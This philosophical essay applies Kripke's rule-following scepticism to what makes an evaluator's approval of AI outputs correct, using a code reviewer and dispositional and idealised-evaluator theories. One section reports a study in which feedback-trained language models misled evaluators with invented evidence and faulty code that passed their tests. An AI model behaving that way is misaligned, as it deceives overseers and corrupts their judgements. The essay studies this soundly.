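We can therefore separate Kripke's problem from the other two by asking whether someone who knew every fact about the evaluator would know which rule she follows. Kripke's sceptic answers no. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, adds that the facts the sceptic grants include the past behaviour and behavioural dispositions of the evaluator's whole community. Ginsborg departs from the common reading by taking the challenge to be about knowledge.

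The test works only if the list of facts leaves out statements such as "her standard is Rule A", which would make the answer trivial. A negative result would not prove indeterminacy, because the missing fact might lie outside her. It might be that one rule is more natural than another, as David Lewis thought, or it might be a fact about meaning that nobody can explain in other terms.

### Does the argument prove too much?

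Anyone who can add can check Kripke's own example, 68 + 57. The woman in the story simply hadn't worked it out before. So if his argument succeeds, it applies as much to the ten-line program that the reviewer will read tomorrow as to one of 50,000 lines. Her verdicts so far also fit a rule that calls for the opposite verdicts from tomorrow morning. Kripke further reasons that if nothing made it true that the woman meant addition in the past, nothing makes it true now. By the same reasoning, even the reviewer's approval of a short program she has just checked would not be approval by any particular standard.

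She can't answer the sceptic by appealing to what she privately had in mind. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that scepticism about linguistic meaning must extend to thought. Some philosophers hold that words get their meaning from thoughts, and others that thoughts get their content from language. On either view, if the sceptic is right about one, he is right about the other. The sceptic's argument also relies only on the fact that a meaning sorts endlessly many cases into correct and incorrect ones. If someone means horse by "horse", Boghossian points out, the word applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri. The thought "this program is fine" also sorts endlessly many cases, so it faces the same challenge.

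Critics can use this result in two ways. They can treat it as a refutation of the sceptic's argument, because if nobody means anything, the sceptic's own sentences don't mean anything either, so one of his premises must be false. Or they can say the argument is irrelevant to AI training, because it gives no more reason to worry about uncheckable outputs than about checkable ones.

The sceptic's challenge applies to plans as well as to statements of fact. So we can't confine the sceptic's conclusion to approval on the ground that approving a program may be more like announcing a plan to deploy it than stating a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a composer, Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" We would ordinarily take him to be planning to write a fugue, but a sceptic can propose that his plan is to write a fugue before a certain date and a novel after it. Whatever rules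 out the second reading has to be a fact about Glenn or the people he talks to, and the sceptic says we can't find such a fact. Calling all claims about a person's standard false but useful doesn't avoid the problem, because this view needs a rule for when such claims are useful, and the sceptic will ask what fixes that rule.

The objection gives good reason to think the sceptic's argument goes wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show where, or how far any given standard reaches. People can mean something definite by a word without having settled whether it applies in every case. The philosopher George Wilson draws a related lesson from Kripke. He accepts that there are no facts about meaning of the kind the sceptic demands, in which a speaker picks out a standard in advance, but denies that this makes language meaningless. He thinks that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over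 the course of time".

### What addition has and approval lacks

Suppose, then, that meaning in general is safe and that people mean what we ordinarily take them to mean. Addition is then secure even for numbers that no one will ever write down, because mathematicians agree on a recursive definition of it:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

The second line requires 68 + 57 to be one more than 68 + 56, which is one more than 68 + 55, and so on down to 68 + 0, which is 68 by the first line. Adding 1 to 68 fifty-seven times gives 125. Quus does not satisfy the second line, because 68 quus 57 and 68 quus 56 are both 5, when the first should be one more than the second. Kripke's sceptic would reply that the definition also has deviant readings, but we have just set that reply aside.

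The reviewer has no comparable definition of approval. No agreed equation derives the verdict on a longer program from her verdicts on programs of up to 1,000 lines. Rule A and Rule B each give a verdict on every program, but which of them she has been following may be unsettled, since she has never had to choose between a program that works and one that satisfies her. This claim is much narrower than Kripke's. It does not call into question her verdicts on short programs, where the two rules agree, and it explains why longer programs cause special trouble.

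The lack of a definition does not prove that there is no right extension. People were surely adding for thousands of years before nineteenth-century mathematicians wrote down the recursive equations that define addition, so a practice can have a definite standard that nobody has stated. But people who disagreed about a sum could redo it and would nearly always agree, whereas reviewers who disagree about a program they can't understand have no such procedure.

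Some approval comes with something like a definition. If a bank's contract gives the formula for interest, and the reviewer has agreed to approve exactly the programs that compute it, then the program with the leap-year fault deserves rejection, however long it is and even if no one notices the fault. If the request was for software that is "robust" or "easy to maintain", there may be no such formula. The narrow claim will therefore be true of some standards and false of others.

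### The islanders and the aeroplane

The philosopher of language Mark Wilson described a standard that seems to leave cases undecided in this way in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). Jackman (1999) retells the story in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*. The Druids, an isolated people, live on an island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. They call each of these creatures an "ave". A Druid named Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. Both beliefs are true on his island, and his use of the word fits "bird" and "flying thing" equally well.

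Then an aeroplane arrives. If Edwin first sees it in the sky, he calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands and he finds that it isn't alive, he concludes that not all aves are living things. If he first sees it on the ground, he thinks it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that things other than aves can fly. Either way, he believes he is using the word as he always has and has only corrected a false belief about aves.

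The same could happen to the code reviewer. Suppose the first long program to cause her trouble is the tidy one with the leap-year fault, and customers complain about their interest. She could sincerely say that she only ever cared whether programs worked, and that readable code was a way to tell. Suppose instead that her first difficult case is the correct but baffling program, and her team spends a month failing to modify it. She could then say, just as sincerely, that she has always insisted on code people can understand.

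Three accounts of Edwin's word are possible:

- "Ave" already had one of the two meanings, and in one version of the story Edwin gets it wrong.
- Before the aeroplane came, nothing settled whether "ave" covered it, and Edwin's first reaction extended the word.
- Edwin's later use makes it true that he meant flying thing, or bird, all along.

Jackman defends the last of these, which philosophers call *temporal externalism*, with an example from zoology. Around 1820 naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a zebra found in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe. They later learned that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and belong to one species. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. Only the Kenyan animals have striped feet,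 so on his view the truth of "Grant's zebra has striped feet", spoken in 1820, depends on where the naturalists went next.

On this view, the meaning that later use gives a word must preserve enough of the beliefs and applications that speakers already hold firmly, and no rival meaning may preserve significantly more. Jackman calls a word's extension "settled" at a given time if it comes out the same in every future open at that time. A standard can thus be settled for some cases and not others. Rules A, B and C all approve a program of 50,000 lines that does what the user asked, reads well and passes its tests. If those are the only continuations open to the reviewer, the correct verdict on that program is already approval. She still can't be sure of it, because for all she can tell the program hides a fault. She would then not know the right verdict on this program, whereas the baffling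 program would not yet have one.

If we apply Jackman's account to approval, it has the awkward consequence that whoever chose which long programs the reviewer saw first would help determine what she had approved of all along. A developer could train a model on her verdicts, then show her a well-chosen case and thereby make it true that the model had been right from the start.

*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* makes a different objection. Edwin's beliefs about aves develop differently in the two stories, yet in both he feels that his understanding has stayed the same. The paper argues that this constancy requires a standing background belief, which could guide him through either story only if it already allowed for events he can't foresee. A simpler explanation of the feeling is that Edwin revises whichever belief is easier to give up and then reads the result back into his past.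 But that explanation supports the view that nothing was settled beforehand at least as well as it supports Jackman's view.

Jackman's later paper, *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, argues that we credit past speakers with meanings more definite than their use up to that time could support. He concludes that either later use also counts, or meaning does not depend on use. A third response is that their meanings were less definite than we suppose. In *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019), Jussi Haukioja argues that whether later use counts depends on whether speakers are disposed to reassess what they said in light of it. He expects them to be so disposed with some words for natural kinds. A naturalist might well defer to later zoology about zebras, but it is less obvious that the reviewer would withdraw an approval on learning what reviewers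 will think in thirty years.

### Are verdicts on unexamined cases already fixed?

The first account of "ave" relies on an idea that Crispin Wright has questioned for most of his career. In *Replies Part I*, Wright (2012) recalls that he came to the issue in 1965 through Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We naturally think that each instance is already true or false, since any given even number either is the sum of two primes or is not. But people can check only a tiny initial stretch of the numbers, and most numbers are so large that no one could even understand a statement of the instance. On the natural view, which Wright calls *investigation-independence*, a statement's meaning and the facts together settle whether it is true, whatever we are inclined to judge.

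That sounds like a truism, and so does the claim that we give our words their meaning by how we use them. Wright finds it hard to hold both. If meaning comes from our practice, which deals only with fairly small numbers, it is hard to see how we created a meaning that covers all the larger ones.

In *Rule-Following Without Reasons* (2007), Wright separates this problem from Kripke's, which is about which rule someone is following. Even if we knew that the reviewer follows Rule A, Wright could still ask what makes that rule already require a particular verdict on a program no one has read. He considers the reply that rules just do cover new cases, so asking what settles their requirements is like asking what settles the shape of a triangle. Wright answers that he can make a triangle by drawing one, but he doesn't see how he could make something that carries instructions for situations he never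 thought about.

He sees a problem with each of the two obvious ways to explain such instructions. If a rule's requirements hold regardless of anyone's judgement, it is mysterious how we set them up or keep track of them. If they consist in what the community would judge, it seems that the whole community could never be wrong about them.

McDowell thinks we lose too much by giving up investigation-independence. In *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, McDowell (1984) describes our ordinary idea of meaning as a kind of contract, in which someone who learns a word becomes obliged to judge in certain ways later on. Without this idea of meaning, he argues, we lose the ordinary notion of objectivity, that things are a certain way whether or not anybody investigates them. In the reviewer's case, nothing would make it true that the accounting software miscalculates interest until somebody checked,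 even though it had been paying customers the wrong amounts since the last leap year.

That is a strong reason to keep investigation-independence for claims about the program, but a weaker reason to extend it to the reviewer's approval. We can hold that the fault was there all along and still doubt that her standard already covered the correct but baffling program. That doubt doesn't imply that whatever she says about that program will be correct. Wright calls the idea that a rule requires whatever we take it to require a "fatal simplification", because it leaves no requirement for anyone to meet. If her existing standard doesn't cover the program, her first verdict on it is a decision that the standard makes neither correct nor mistaken.

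### Telling ignorance from indeterminacy

Based on the case of the islanders, researchers could randomly divide a large number of reviewers into two groups. One group would first see tidy programs with hidden faults and learn about the faults after approving them. The other would first see baffling programs and learn that they work after rejecting them. Both groups would then see both kinds of program with all the relevant information.

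If the groups end up agreeing, and the reviewers who changed their verdicts regard the earlier ones as mistakes, that is evidence that they already had a standard and had misapplied it. If the groups still disagree, and each is convinced that it is judging as it always did, the order of the cases has probably shaped the standard. Different standards among individual reviewers could not easily explain the disagreement, because random assignment would spread them across both groups. Agreement is harder to interpret, because something in the final stage of the experiment might have pushed everyone toward the same verdicts.

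Commitments that reviewers made before the hard cases arose are also evidence. A written guideline requiring reviewers to reject working code that no one on the team can follow would show that the baffling program already had a correct verdict, even if a particular reviewer had forgotten the guideline. Two unranked guidelines, one to approve whatever meets the specification and one to reject whatever nobody can follow, would leave the team in the position Edwin was in before the aeroplane. A reviewer's confidence that she has always judged by one standard is much weaker evidence, because Edwin is equally confident in both stories.

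None of this evidence would move Kripke's sceptic, who grants all such facts and denies that they fix a rule.

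## Do the evaluator's own dispositions fix the extension?

The facts that Kripke's sceptic grants include the evaluator's *dispositions*, her tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Before anyone asked the woman for 68 + 57, it was already true that she would answer 125 if asked. In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman calls the appeal to dispositions the natural and obvious reply to the sceptic, since what she would have said is a good reason to think that she meant addition.

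Applied to approval, the simplest version of this reply is that the correct verdict on an output is the one the evaluator is disposed to give if asked. Guardo's *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* uses an invented colour word to show why such views are attractive. Speakers use "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe, then come across a shade they have never seen. Their past use does not settle whether the word covers the new shade, but they may have been disposed all along to call it karatakai, and that disposition could settle it.

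The code reviewer also has dispositions that go beyond her record. If she received a 1,200-line program tomorrow, she would read it as she read the others rather than just look at the test results. That counts against Rule C, which switches to the supplied tests after line 1,000, even though her past verdicts fit it perfectly.

### Where her dispositions run out or go wrong

The sceptic can respond by redefining quus so that it agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for a person to add, and gives 5 for anything larger. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls numbers *inaccessible* if they are so long that a person would die before taking them in. The *finitude problem* is that a person has no disposition to answer with the sum of inaccessible numbers, so her answers cannot show that she means addition and not the new quus.

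The *error problem* arises even with small numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say she is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she is correctly computing a different function, addition without carrying.

With approval, we need to separate cases where the evaluator would give no verdict, cases where she would give a mistaken one, and cases where her verdict would depend on how someone presented the output.

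If the reviewer reads 200 lines of code an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, she reads 400,000 lines a year. A program of 20 million lines would take her fifty years, which is probably longer than her career. Jackman finds the finitude problem less shocking than the original puzzle about quus, partly because nobody can give a concrete example of two numbers on which the rival functions differ. With software we can easily give examples, because people rely on programs of this size every day.

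She may have a policy for programs she can't finish reviewing, such as rejecting them. Then she does have a disposition, so on the simple view rejection is correct whatever the program does. But if the review form offered a "can't tell" option, she might choose that instead, so the correct verdict would depend on the design of the form.

The accounting software with the leap-year fault is a different kind of case, because she would read it and confidently approve it. Under the simple view, her approval cannot be a mistake. The view also implies that an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe, has learned the evaluator's standard perfectly.

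Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, points out that a wrong response may come from a false belief rather than an unusual meaning. Someone who understands the word "horse" may still call cows "horses" on a dark, foggy night because he thinks they are horses. The reviewer may likewise approve the accounting software because she applies Rule A and falsely believes that the program works. Or she may apply Rule B, under which her satisfaction is enough. Her verdict is the same either way, so it does not show which rule she is applying.

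Her verdict may also depend on how a program is presented. She might approve a program that comes with a confident summary and reject the same program when she sees only the code. She has both dispositions at once, just as a person can be disposed to grant a favour when asked politely and refuse it when asked rudely. On the simple view, it is then correct both to approve the program and to reject it. A defender could say that her verdict is about the program together with its summary, but then improving the summary would be as good a way to deserve her approval as fixing a fault in the program.

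### What people approved after training on human feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether training language models on human feedback makes people approve incorrect outputs more often. They asked people to judge whether outputs from models before and after this training were correct, usually within three to ten minutes, and compared the judgements with known correct answers. The models answered questions about long passages in one task and wrote programs in the other.

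The training made the models' outputs more convincing but did not make the models better at either task. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1% for the questions and by 18.3% for the programs. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people devised.

These figures show how strange the simple view is as an account of correct approval, though they don't estimate how often people now approve wrong outputs, because today's models are far more capable. On the simple view, the models had improved, since people were disposed to approve more of their outputs. Wen and colleagues could call the additional approvals errors only because they had an answer key that did not depend on the evaluators' verdicts.

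A defender of dispositions could reply that three to ten minutes is too short and that we should ask what these people would have said under better conditions. Most of the more sophisticated versions of the view develop some form of this reply.

### Blackburn's glass

Blackburn (1984) argued that finite things can have unlimited dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains his argument with a fragile glass, which is disposed to break at infinitely many places and times, and when struck in infinitely many ways. It would break if struck on a planet near Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Perhaps a person's disposition to add likewise extends to numbers she will never reach. Blackburn explains this disposition in terms of repeating procedures she already uses.

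Boghossian agrees that finite things can have unlimited dispositions, but denies that every finite thing has every unlimited disposition we might attribute to it. We can imagine the glass on another planet without changing the glass. To imagine a person adding two inaccessible numbers, we have to give her a different brain and a much longer life. He compares this to saying that a Volkswagen Golf can overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley because it could if it were as powerful as a Ferrari, which doesn't show what the Golf can do now.

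Defenders of the dispositional view also argue that a disposition can be hidden without being lost. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break when dropped. A short life might hide a person's disposition to add huge numbers in the same way. Boghossian, following Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird, replies that the foam is outside the glass, whereas the limits on a person's computing power are part of her.

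When we ask what the reviewer is disposed to do, we may therefore change her circumstances but not her basic abilities. Suppose she would miss the leap-year fault in an hour's review but find it in a quiet week. Then she already has a disposition to reject the program after a quiet week, and a deadline only prevents her from acting on it. But she has no disposition to reject the 20-million-line program after reading all of it, because she could never read all of it. We also cannot attribute to her the verdict she would give with a far better memory. That would be an improved evaluator's verdict, and we would need a reason to treat it as hers.

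The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* explain that, according to this argument, the reviewer's extended dispositions toward such programs do not exist, rather than being unknown to us. If only dispositions could settle her standard, there would be no right verdict on the longest programs for developers to discover.

### A wire that breaks

Some philosophers reply that a person can have a rule in place even if she can't apply it to every case. C. B. Martin and John Heil suggest that someone who can add is "ready to go" for numbers she can't yet take in. If she became able to consider them, she would not need a new disposition to add them. Similarly, a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, keeps its instructions separate from the numbers it works on, so we can describe its instructions without specifying how much memory it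 has.

Boghossian answers that we still have to say which rule the relevant part of her brain follows. He borrows an example from Edward Stabler, in which a wire carries electrical pulses from an input to an output. If we read the number of pulses as a number, the wire gives back whatever number it receives. Now suppose that it breaks after the fifty-seventh pulse. We would normally say that it was computing this function until it broke. But we could also describe it as computing a different function without any fault:

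Bent(x) = x, if x is less than 58

Bent(x) = 0, otherwise

If we intended the wire to compute Bent, *continuing* to carry pulses would be a malfunction. What counts as a malfunction depends on what we take to be a machine's normal operation, which its designer's intentions help to determine. Boghossian argues that we can't explain our own meanings this way, because our intentions need the same explanation of their content as our words do. He also doubts that evolution can settle which function a brain computes for inaccessible numbers, since natural selection wouldn't favour one answer over another.

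The reviewer's attention is much like the wire. Suppose she reads carefully for 3,000 lines, then starts to skim and relies on the test results. We could say that she follows Rule A but gets tired, or that she correctly follows a variant of Rule C that switches to the tests after 3,000 lines. Her employer would presumably choose the first description because the firm hired her to find faults. But that reason appeals to the firm's intentions as well as her dispositions.

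### Warren's normal conditions

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) gives one of the most developed defences of dispositions. Warren introduces *composite dispositions* to solve the finitude problem, as Guardo explains. We add long numbers column by column. A person may die before she finishes adding two enormous numbers, but for each column she is disposed to add the digits and write down the result. Warren counts these small dispositions together as a composite disposition to give the correct sum.

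Guardo replies that having a composite disposition is like buying the bricks for a house, which is not the same as buying the house. We have said only that the person can do many small sums. Whether the reviewer's judgements about small parts of a program can add up to a judgement about the whole is a further question.

Warren's answer to the error problem is to ignore some of a person's responses. He requires the meaning-fixing dispositions to satisfy three conditions:

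- The situation is *normal*, so nothing inside or outside the person is interfering with her general cognitive functioning.
- The disposition is *general*, so she gives the same answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations.
- The answer is *stable*, so the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more attempts.

A person means addition by "+" if her dispositions to answer with the sum meet these conditions. So she can give a wrong answer when drunk or exhausted and still mean addition. The same conditions would exclude many of the reviewer's careless verdicts. If she approves a bad program late on a Friday but would usually reject it after a night's sleep, her Friday verdict is a mistake.

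But suppose she is sober, well rested, and in a quiet office, and still approves the accounting software. She checks it again the next day and approves it again, because she never thinks of leap years. Her approval meets all three conditions, so Warren's account would make it correct. Berg gives a similar case, in which someone who doesn't know how elms differ from beeches can consistently call both "elms" in good light. Warren's account implies that by "elm" he means *elm or beech*, even if he insists that elms and beeches are different trees.

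Warren admits that errors remain possible in normal situations, because his conditions may not exclude every interfering factor. Berg objects that Warren thereby gives up the central claim. If people's dispositions in normal situations determine what they mean, their responses in those situations cannot be mistakes. To call some of them mistakes, Warren needs a standard other than those dispositions.

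The word "normal" is also a problem. A person's dispositions would be different without oxygen, but we don't say that oxygen interferes with her thinking. Warren explains this by how her cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. This explanation is reasonable for oxygen and uses no facts about meaning, but it helps less with the reviewer. People did not evolve to read 50,000-line programs, and if she learned her trade on short programs, she learned it on cases where Rules A and B agree. We also can't tell from her history whether it is normal for her to see a program with a summary or without one.

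The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection is more general. Infinitely many functions differ from addition, and a person who meant any one of them could still be disposed to mistakenly answer with the sum. Warren's normal situations would have to exclude all these possibilities, and it is hard to see how they could without a clause saying she means addition, which would make the account assume what it was supposed to explain.

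Berg adds a rule that passes Warren's tests of stability and generality. Under this rule, a person follows addition on most attempts at a sum but follows quus on prime-numbered attempts (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). Primes become rarer as numbers grow, from 25% of the first 100 numbers to about 7.8% of the first million. A person who always answers with the sum therefore breaks Berg's rule on a share of attempts that approaches zero. By Warren's tests, her answers fit that rule as well as they fit addition. This objection depends on the details of Warren's definitions, and he might repair them. The leap-year case is harder for him because it needs no strange rule.

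### Why should those dispositions count?

Guardo thinks that even a successful repair would leave a deeper problem, which he calls the *Privilege Argument*. Suppose Warren has found a class of a person's dispositions that matches addition perfectly. That person also has dispositions to give other answers when drunk, hurried or distracted, and these are just as real. Guardo asks why the dispositions in Warren's class should determine what the person means when the others do not.

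We can't say that these dispositions count because they produce the right answers. The sum is the right answer only if she means addition, and on this theory she means addition only if these dispositions are the ones that count.

Appealing to her dispositions in *ideal* conditions is no clear improvement, because each way of defining those conditions has a problem. If we give her unlimited time and a much bigger brain, we change the person we are asking about. If we give her only a long life and a lifetime's supply of paper and pencils, she might still make the same mistakes. If we choose some other definition because it gives us addition, we have again assumed the answer. Guardo also considers *standard* conditions, the ones in which people usually speak, but sees no reason why being usual should make a response correct.

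Guardo argues that other scientific reductions face the same demands, though defenders might deny this. Neuroscientists who identify stored general knowledge with facts about the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, can say why they chose that part. They can point to brain scans and patients with brain injuries, and roughly explain how the neocortex stores this knowledge. Guardo wants a comparable explanation of how certain dispositions make an answer correct.

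The reviewer's verdicts after ten minutes could differ from her verdicts after two days with a debugger, a tool for finding faults in code. Both sets could be stable and still disagree about the accounting software. If we prefer the two-day verdicts because they catch more faults, we are already using Rule A to choose between the sets. If we prefer the ten-minute verdicts because her firm normally allows ten minutes, we need to explain why the firm's timetable should determine what deserves approval.

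A company can decide that approval means the evaluator's verdict after two days with a debugger. It may have excellent reasons, and its definition would be clearer than "what she would approve". But the company would have chosen this standard for its own purposes, which doesn't show that she already held it. Whether the company's reasons could make the standard correct is a question about what she ought to approve.

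### Jackman's whole body of dispositions

Jackman does not choose a special class of dispositions. He thinks Kripke's argument defeats only theories that match each word with a particular disposition. On his *holistic* view, everything a person says and is disposed to say contributes to what she means, and her meaning is roughly the "center of gravity" of all this use. A response is mistaken when it conflicts with others that are more firmly entrenched.

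For example, a man may be disposed to call a distant raccoon in poor light a "cat". He would call it a raccoon if he came closer, and he believes that cats don't turn into raccoons when people approach. His first response counts as a mistake because it conflicts with much of what he would otherwise say. We don't have to say in advance which viewing conditions are normal.

This works well for the leap-year fault. The reviewer would approve the accounting software on reading it. But if a colleague showed her a wrong interest payment, she would withdraw her approval and ask for a correction. She would say that accounting software has to calculate interest correctly, and she wouldn't accept her earlier approval as a defence of the code. Her first approval conflicts with all of these dispositions, so it was a mistake. The same reasoning can deal with some effects of presentation, since she would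 probably agree that a confident summary does not make a faulty program better.

Jackman also answers part of the finitude problem. Someone shown two inaccessible numbers with 5 written underneath as their sum will say there has been an error. If asked to add 1 to a number ending in 7, she will change the 7 to an 8 without reading the earlier digits, however many there are. She cannot complete most sums with such numbers, but these dispositions still favour addition over Kripke's revised quus. Boghossian assumed that all her dispositions fit both functions equally well, but Jackman replies that this is true only of her dispositions to complete calculations.

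The reviewer has similar dispositions. If somebody shows her that a program pays customers the wrong interest, she will object without first asking how many lines it has. Rule C and its variants make the program's length matter, so this disposition counts against all of them, including those that switch at 20 million lines.

Jackman says his answer for inaccessible numbers is only a start. Other functions, such as one whose result differs from the true sum by a single digit, are harder to exclude. He also accepts some indeterminacy in ordinary words. Our use of "red" doesn't seem to draw a perfectly sharp line between red things and everything else, and most people don't find that troubling. He thinks dispositions are more likely to give "plus" a fully determinate meaning than to give "red" one.

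Approval seems closer to "red". When the reviewer learns that the program that baffled her works, she may be disposed to say that she should have approved it, but also that her team should never accept code that nobody can maintain. If neither disposition is clearly more entrenched, there is no centre of gravity. If the order in which she meets the cases determines which disposition prevails, as with the islanders and their aeroplane, her present dispositions may not settle the verdict.

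The evaluator would withdraw her approval if shown a real fault, but she might also withdraw a sound objection if an AI model gave her a persuasive false explanation. Both are changes of mind in response to apparent evidence. On Jackman's view, the second can count as a mistake if the evaluator would reverse it on learning that the explanation was false, but for some outputs she may never be able to learn this.

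The view also doesn't completely escape Guardo's question. We no longer have to explain why normal conditions are special, but we still have to say how to weigh conflicting dispositions. Jackman mentions several aims the weighting could have, such as making as many of a person's beliefs true as possible, or making her as rational as possible. These might give different results for the baffling program. He argues that he can answer the sceptic without a complete theory of the weights. That seems fair for the leap-year fault, where almost everything she would say supports the same answer, but not for cases where the answer depends on the weights.

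### Which rule does each version choose?

The table applies each version to the two 50,000-line programs, assuming that she would not find the leap-year fault by rereading the program but would recognise it if someone showed it to her.

| | Reads well, passes its tests, hides a fault | Correct but baffling | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple view | Approve | Disapprove | Rule B |
| Blackburn's extended dispositions | Approve | Disapprove | Rule B, also for longer programs |
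| Warren's stable dispositions in normal conditions | Approve | Disapprove | Rule B, without careless verdicts |
| Jackman's whole body of dispositions | Disapprove | Depends on her other dispositions | Rule A, or a stricter rule |

The simple view implies Rule B almost by definition, since Rule B approves whatever would satisfy her if she read it. For programs too long to read, the view implies no verdict unless she has another way to judge them. If she would rely on the tests, the view leads to a rule similar to Rule C.

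Blackburn's version would give us Rule A if we could assume that the evaluator's procedure is to check whether a program does what the user asked, but that description already presupposes Rule A. Her responses alone fit equally well with a procedure of reading until she is satisfied. Warren's version comes closer to Rule A as her rechecking improves, but any fault she would consistently miss would still be approved.

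Jackman's version excludes the faulty program and best explains why her approval was a mistake. For the baffling program, Rule A applies if she cares much more about whether software works than about whether people can understand it. The stricter rule, which requires a program both to work and to satisfy her, applies if she would still insist on readable code after learning that the program works.

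His answer assumes that she can recognise the fault, or at least its effects, once somebody points them out. She doesn't need to understand the code to object to a wrong interest payment. Her dispositions give much less guidance about a fault whose effects no one could explain to her, because perhaps nothing anyone could show her would make her withdraw her approval.

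## Would the verdicts of an idealised evaluator fix it?

An evaluator's present dispositions give little guidance about faults that no one could explain to her. Several philosophers and AI researchers propose instead that the correct verdict on an uncheckable output is the one an *idealised evaluator* would give. This is an imagined version of the evaluator with more time, knowledge, memory or reasoning power. Boghossian objects that a person with a better brain has dispositions that the actual person lacks. Defenders of the proposal can accept this, because they think the actual person's dispositions are the wrong ones to consult.

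### From the ideal observer to approval-directed agents

The idea predates AI alignment. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means saying how any ideal observer would react to it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all vividly. He has no personal stake, no special feelings about the people involved and no inconsistent reactions, but is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out moral knowledge because he wanted to explain what moral claims mean, and the explanation would be circular if the observer's reactions depended on already knowing which moral claims were true.

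In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis argued that something is a value if we ourselves, rather than an impartial stranger, would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Valuing a thing means wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires an accurate imagination, not knowledge of every truth. Lewis allowed that people might value different things even under these conditions.

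Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, suggested in 2004 that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky also wanted our own wishes to govern the extrapolation.

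In Christiano's more modest proposal (2014), an *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* writes this rating as V(a), the extent to which the human operator would consider action a to be good "upon reflection". A formal definition of V would need formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection".

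An approval-directed chess program plays the moves that its overseer would think good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepts this limitation because he expects the design to do less harm when it fails than one that pursues a goal. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will do careless work, whereas a system with a badly specified goal may resist correction.

Firth and Lewis were explaining what makes something right or valuable, whereas Christiano was designing a machine. His design could be useful even if the overseer's considered ratings were only a good guide to what the machine should do. So an objection to defining correctness by idealised verdicts may not be an objection to using them in practice.

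### The code reviewer, improved in three ways

Suppose first that the code reviewer keeps her present skills but has a year to review each program. She still approves the accounting software, because she never thinks of leap years however often she rereads it. But she now has time to trace the baffling program piece by piece, finds that it works, and approves it.

With much more expertise, she would know every common error in handling dates and read difficult code fluently. She would then reject the accounting software and approve the program that had baffled her.

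Finally, suppose that after acquiring this expertise she reflects for a long time about what software is for, and her priorities change. She comes to think that a firm should never depend on code its ordinary staff cannot follow. She now rejects both programs, one because of its fault and the other because ordinary staff cannot follow it.

| | Reads well, passes its tests, hides a fault | Correct but baffling | Rule with the same two verdicts |
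|---|---|---|---|
| As she is | Approves | Disapproves | Rule B |
| More time | Approves | Approves | Rule C |
| More expertise | Disapproves | Approves | Rule A |
| More expertise, then new priorities | Disapproves | Disapproves | The stricter rule |

The four versions of the evaluator give all four possible pairs of verdicts, so each rule has a version of her that supports it. "What she would approve if idealised" therefore does not select a rule until somebody specifies how to idealise her.

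When the expert reads these two programs, she is again satisfied by what works, so Rule A and Rule B agree about them if we apply Rule B to her satisfaction. A developer could use her verdicts without finding out which standard the original reviewer held. But the expert will have blind spots of her own, and where she misses a fault the rules will disagree again. To make them agree about every program, we would have to imagine an expert who never misses a failure to do what the user asked, and that description already relies on the standard in Rule A.

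### Kripke's objection and Fodor's reply

Kripke raised this circularity about addition. Suppose we say that the woman asked for 68 + 57 means whatever function she would compute with an enormous brain and an endless life. If we stipulate that she would still answer according to the function she meant all along, her idealised answers would be determinate, but only because we had assumed that she already meant one function and not another.

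Kripke doubted that anyone knows what she would say if we leave that clause out. Nobody knows how a person would behave with a brain stuffed full of extra matter. She might go mad, or start answering by a rule like quus.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor replied to this doubt in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). Physicists accept laws about ideal gases, whose molecules are perfectly elastic and whose containers let nothing through. Fodor pointed out that nobody knows what a world with such molecules and containers would be like. To use the theory, physicists need to know only that an ideal gas would, other things being equal, halve in volume when the pressure on it doubled, and the theory implies this. Similarly, a psychologist need not describe life with an unlimited memory, as long as a good psychological theory implies that someone with such a memory could, other things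 being equal, work out any sum.

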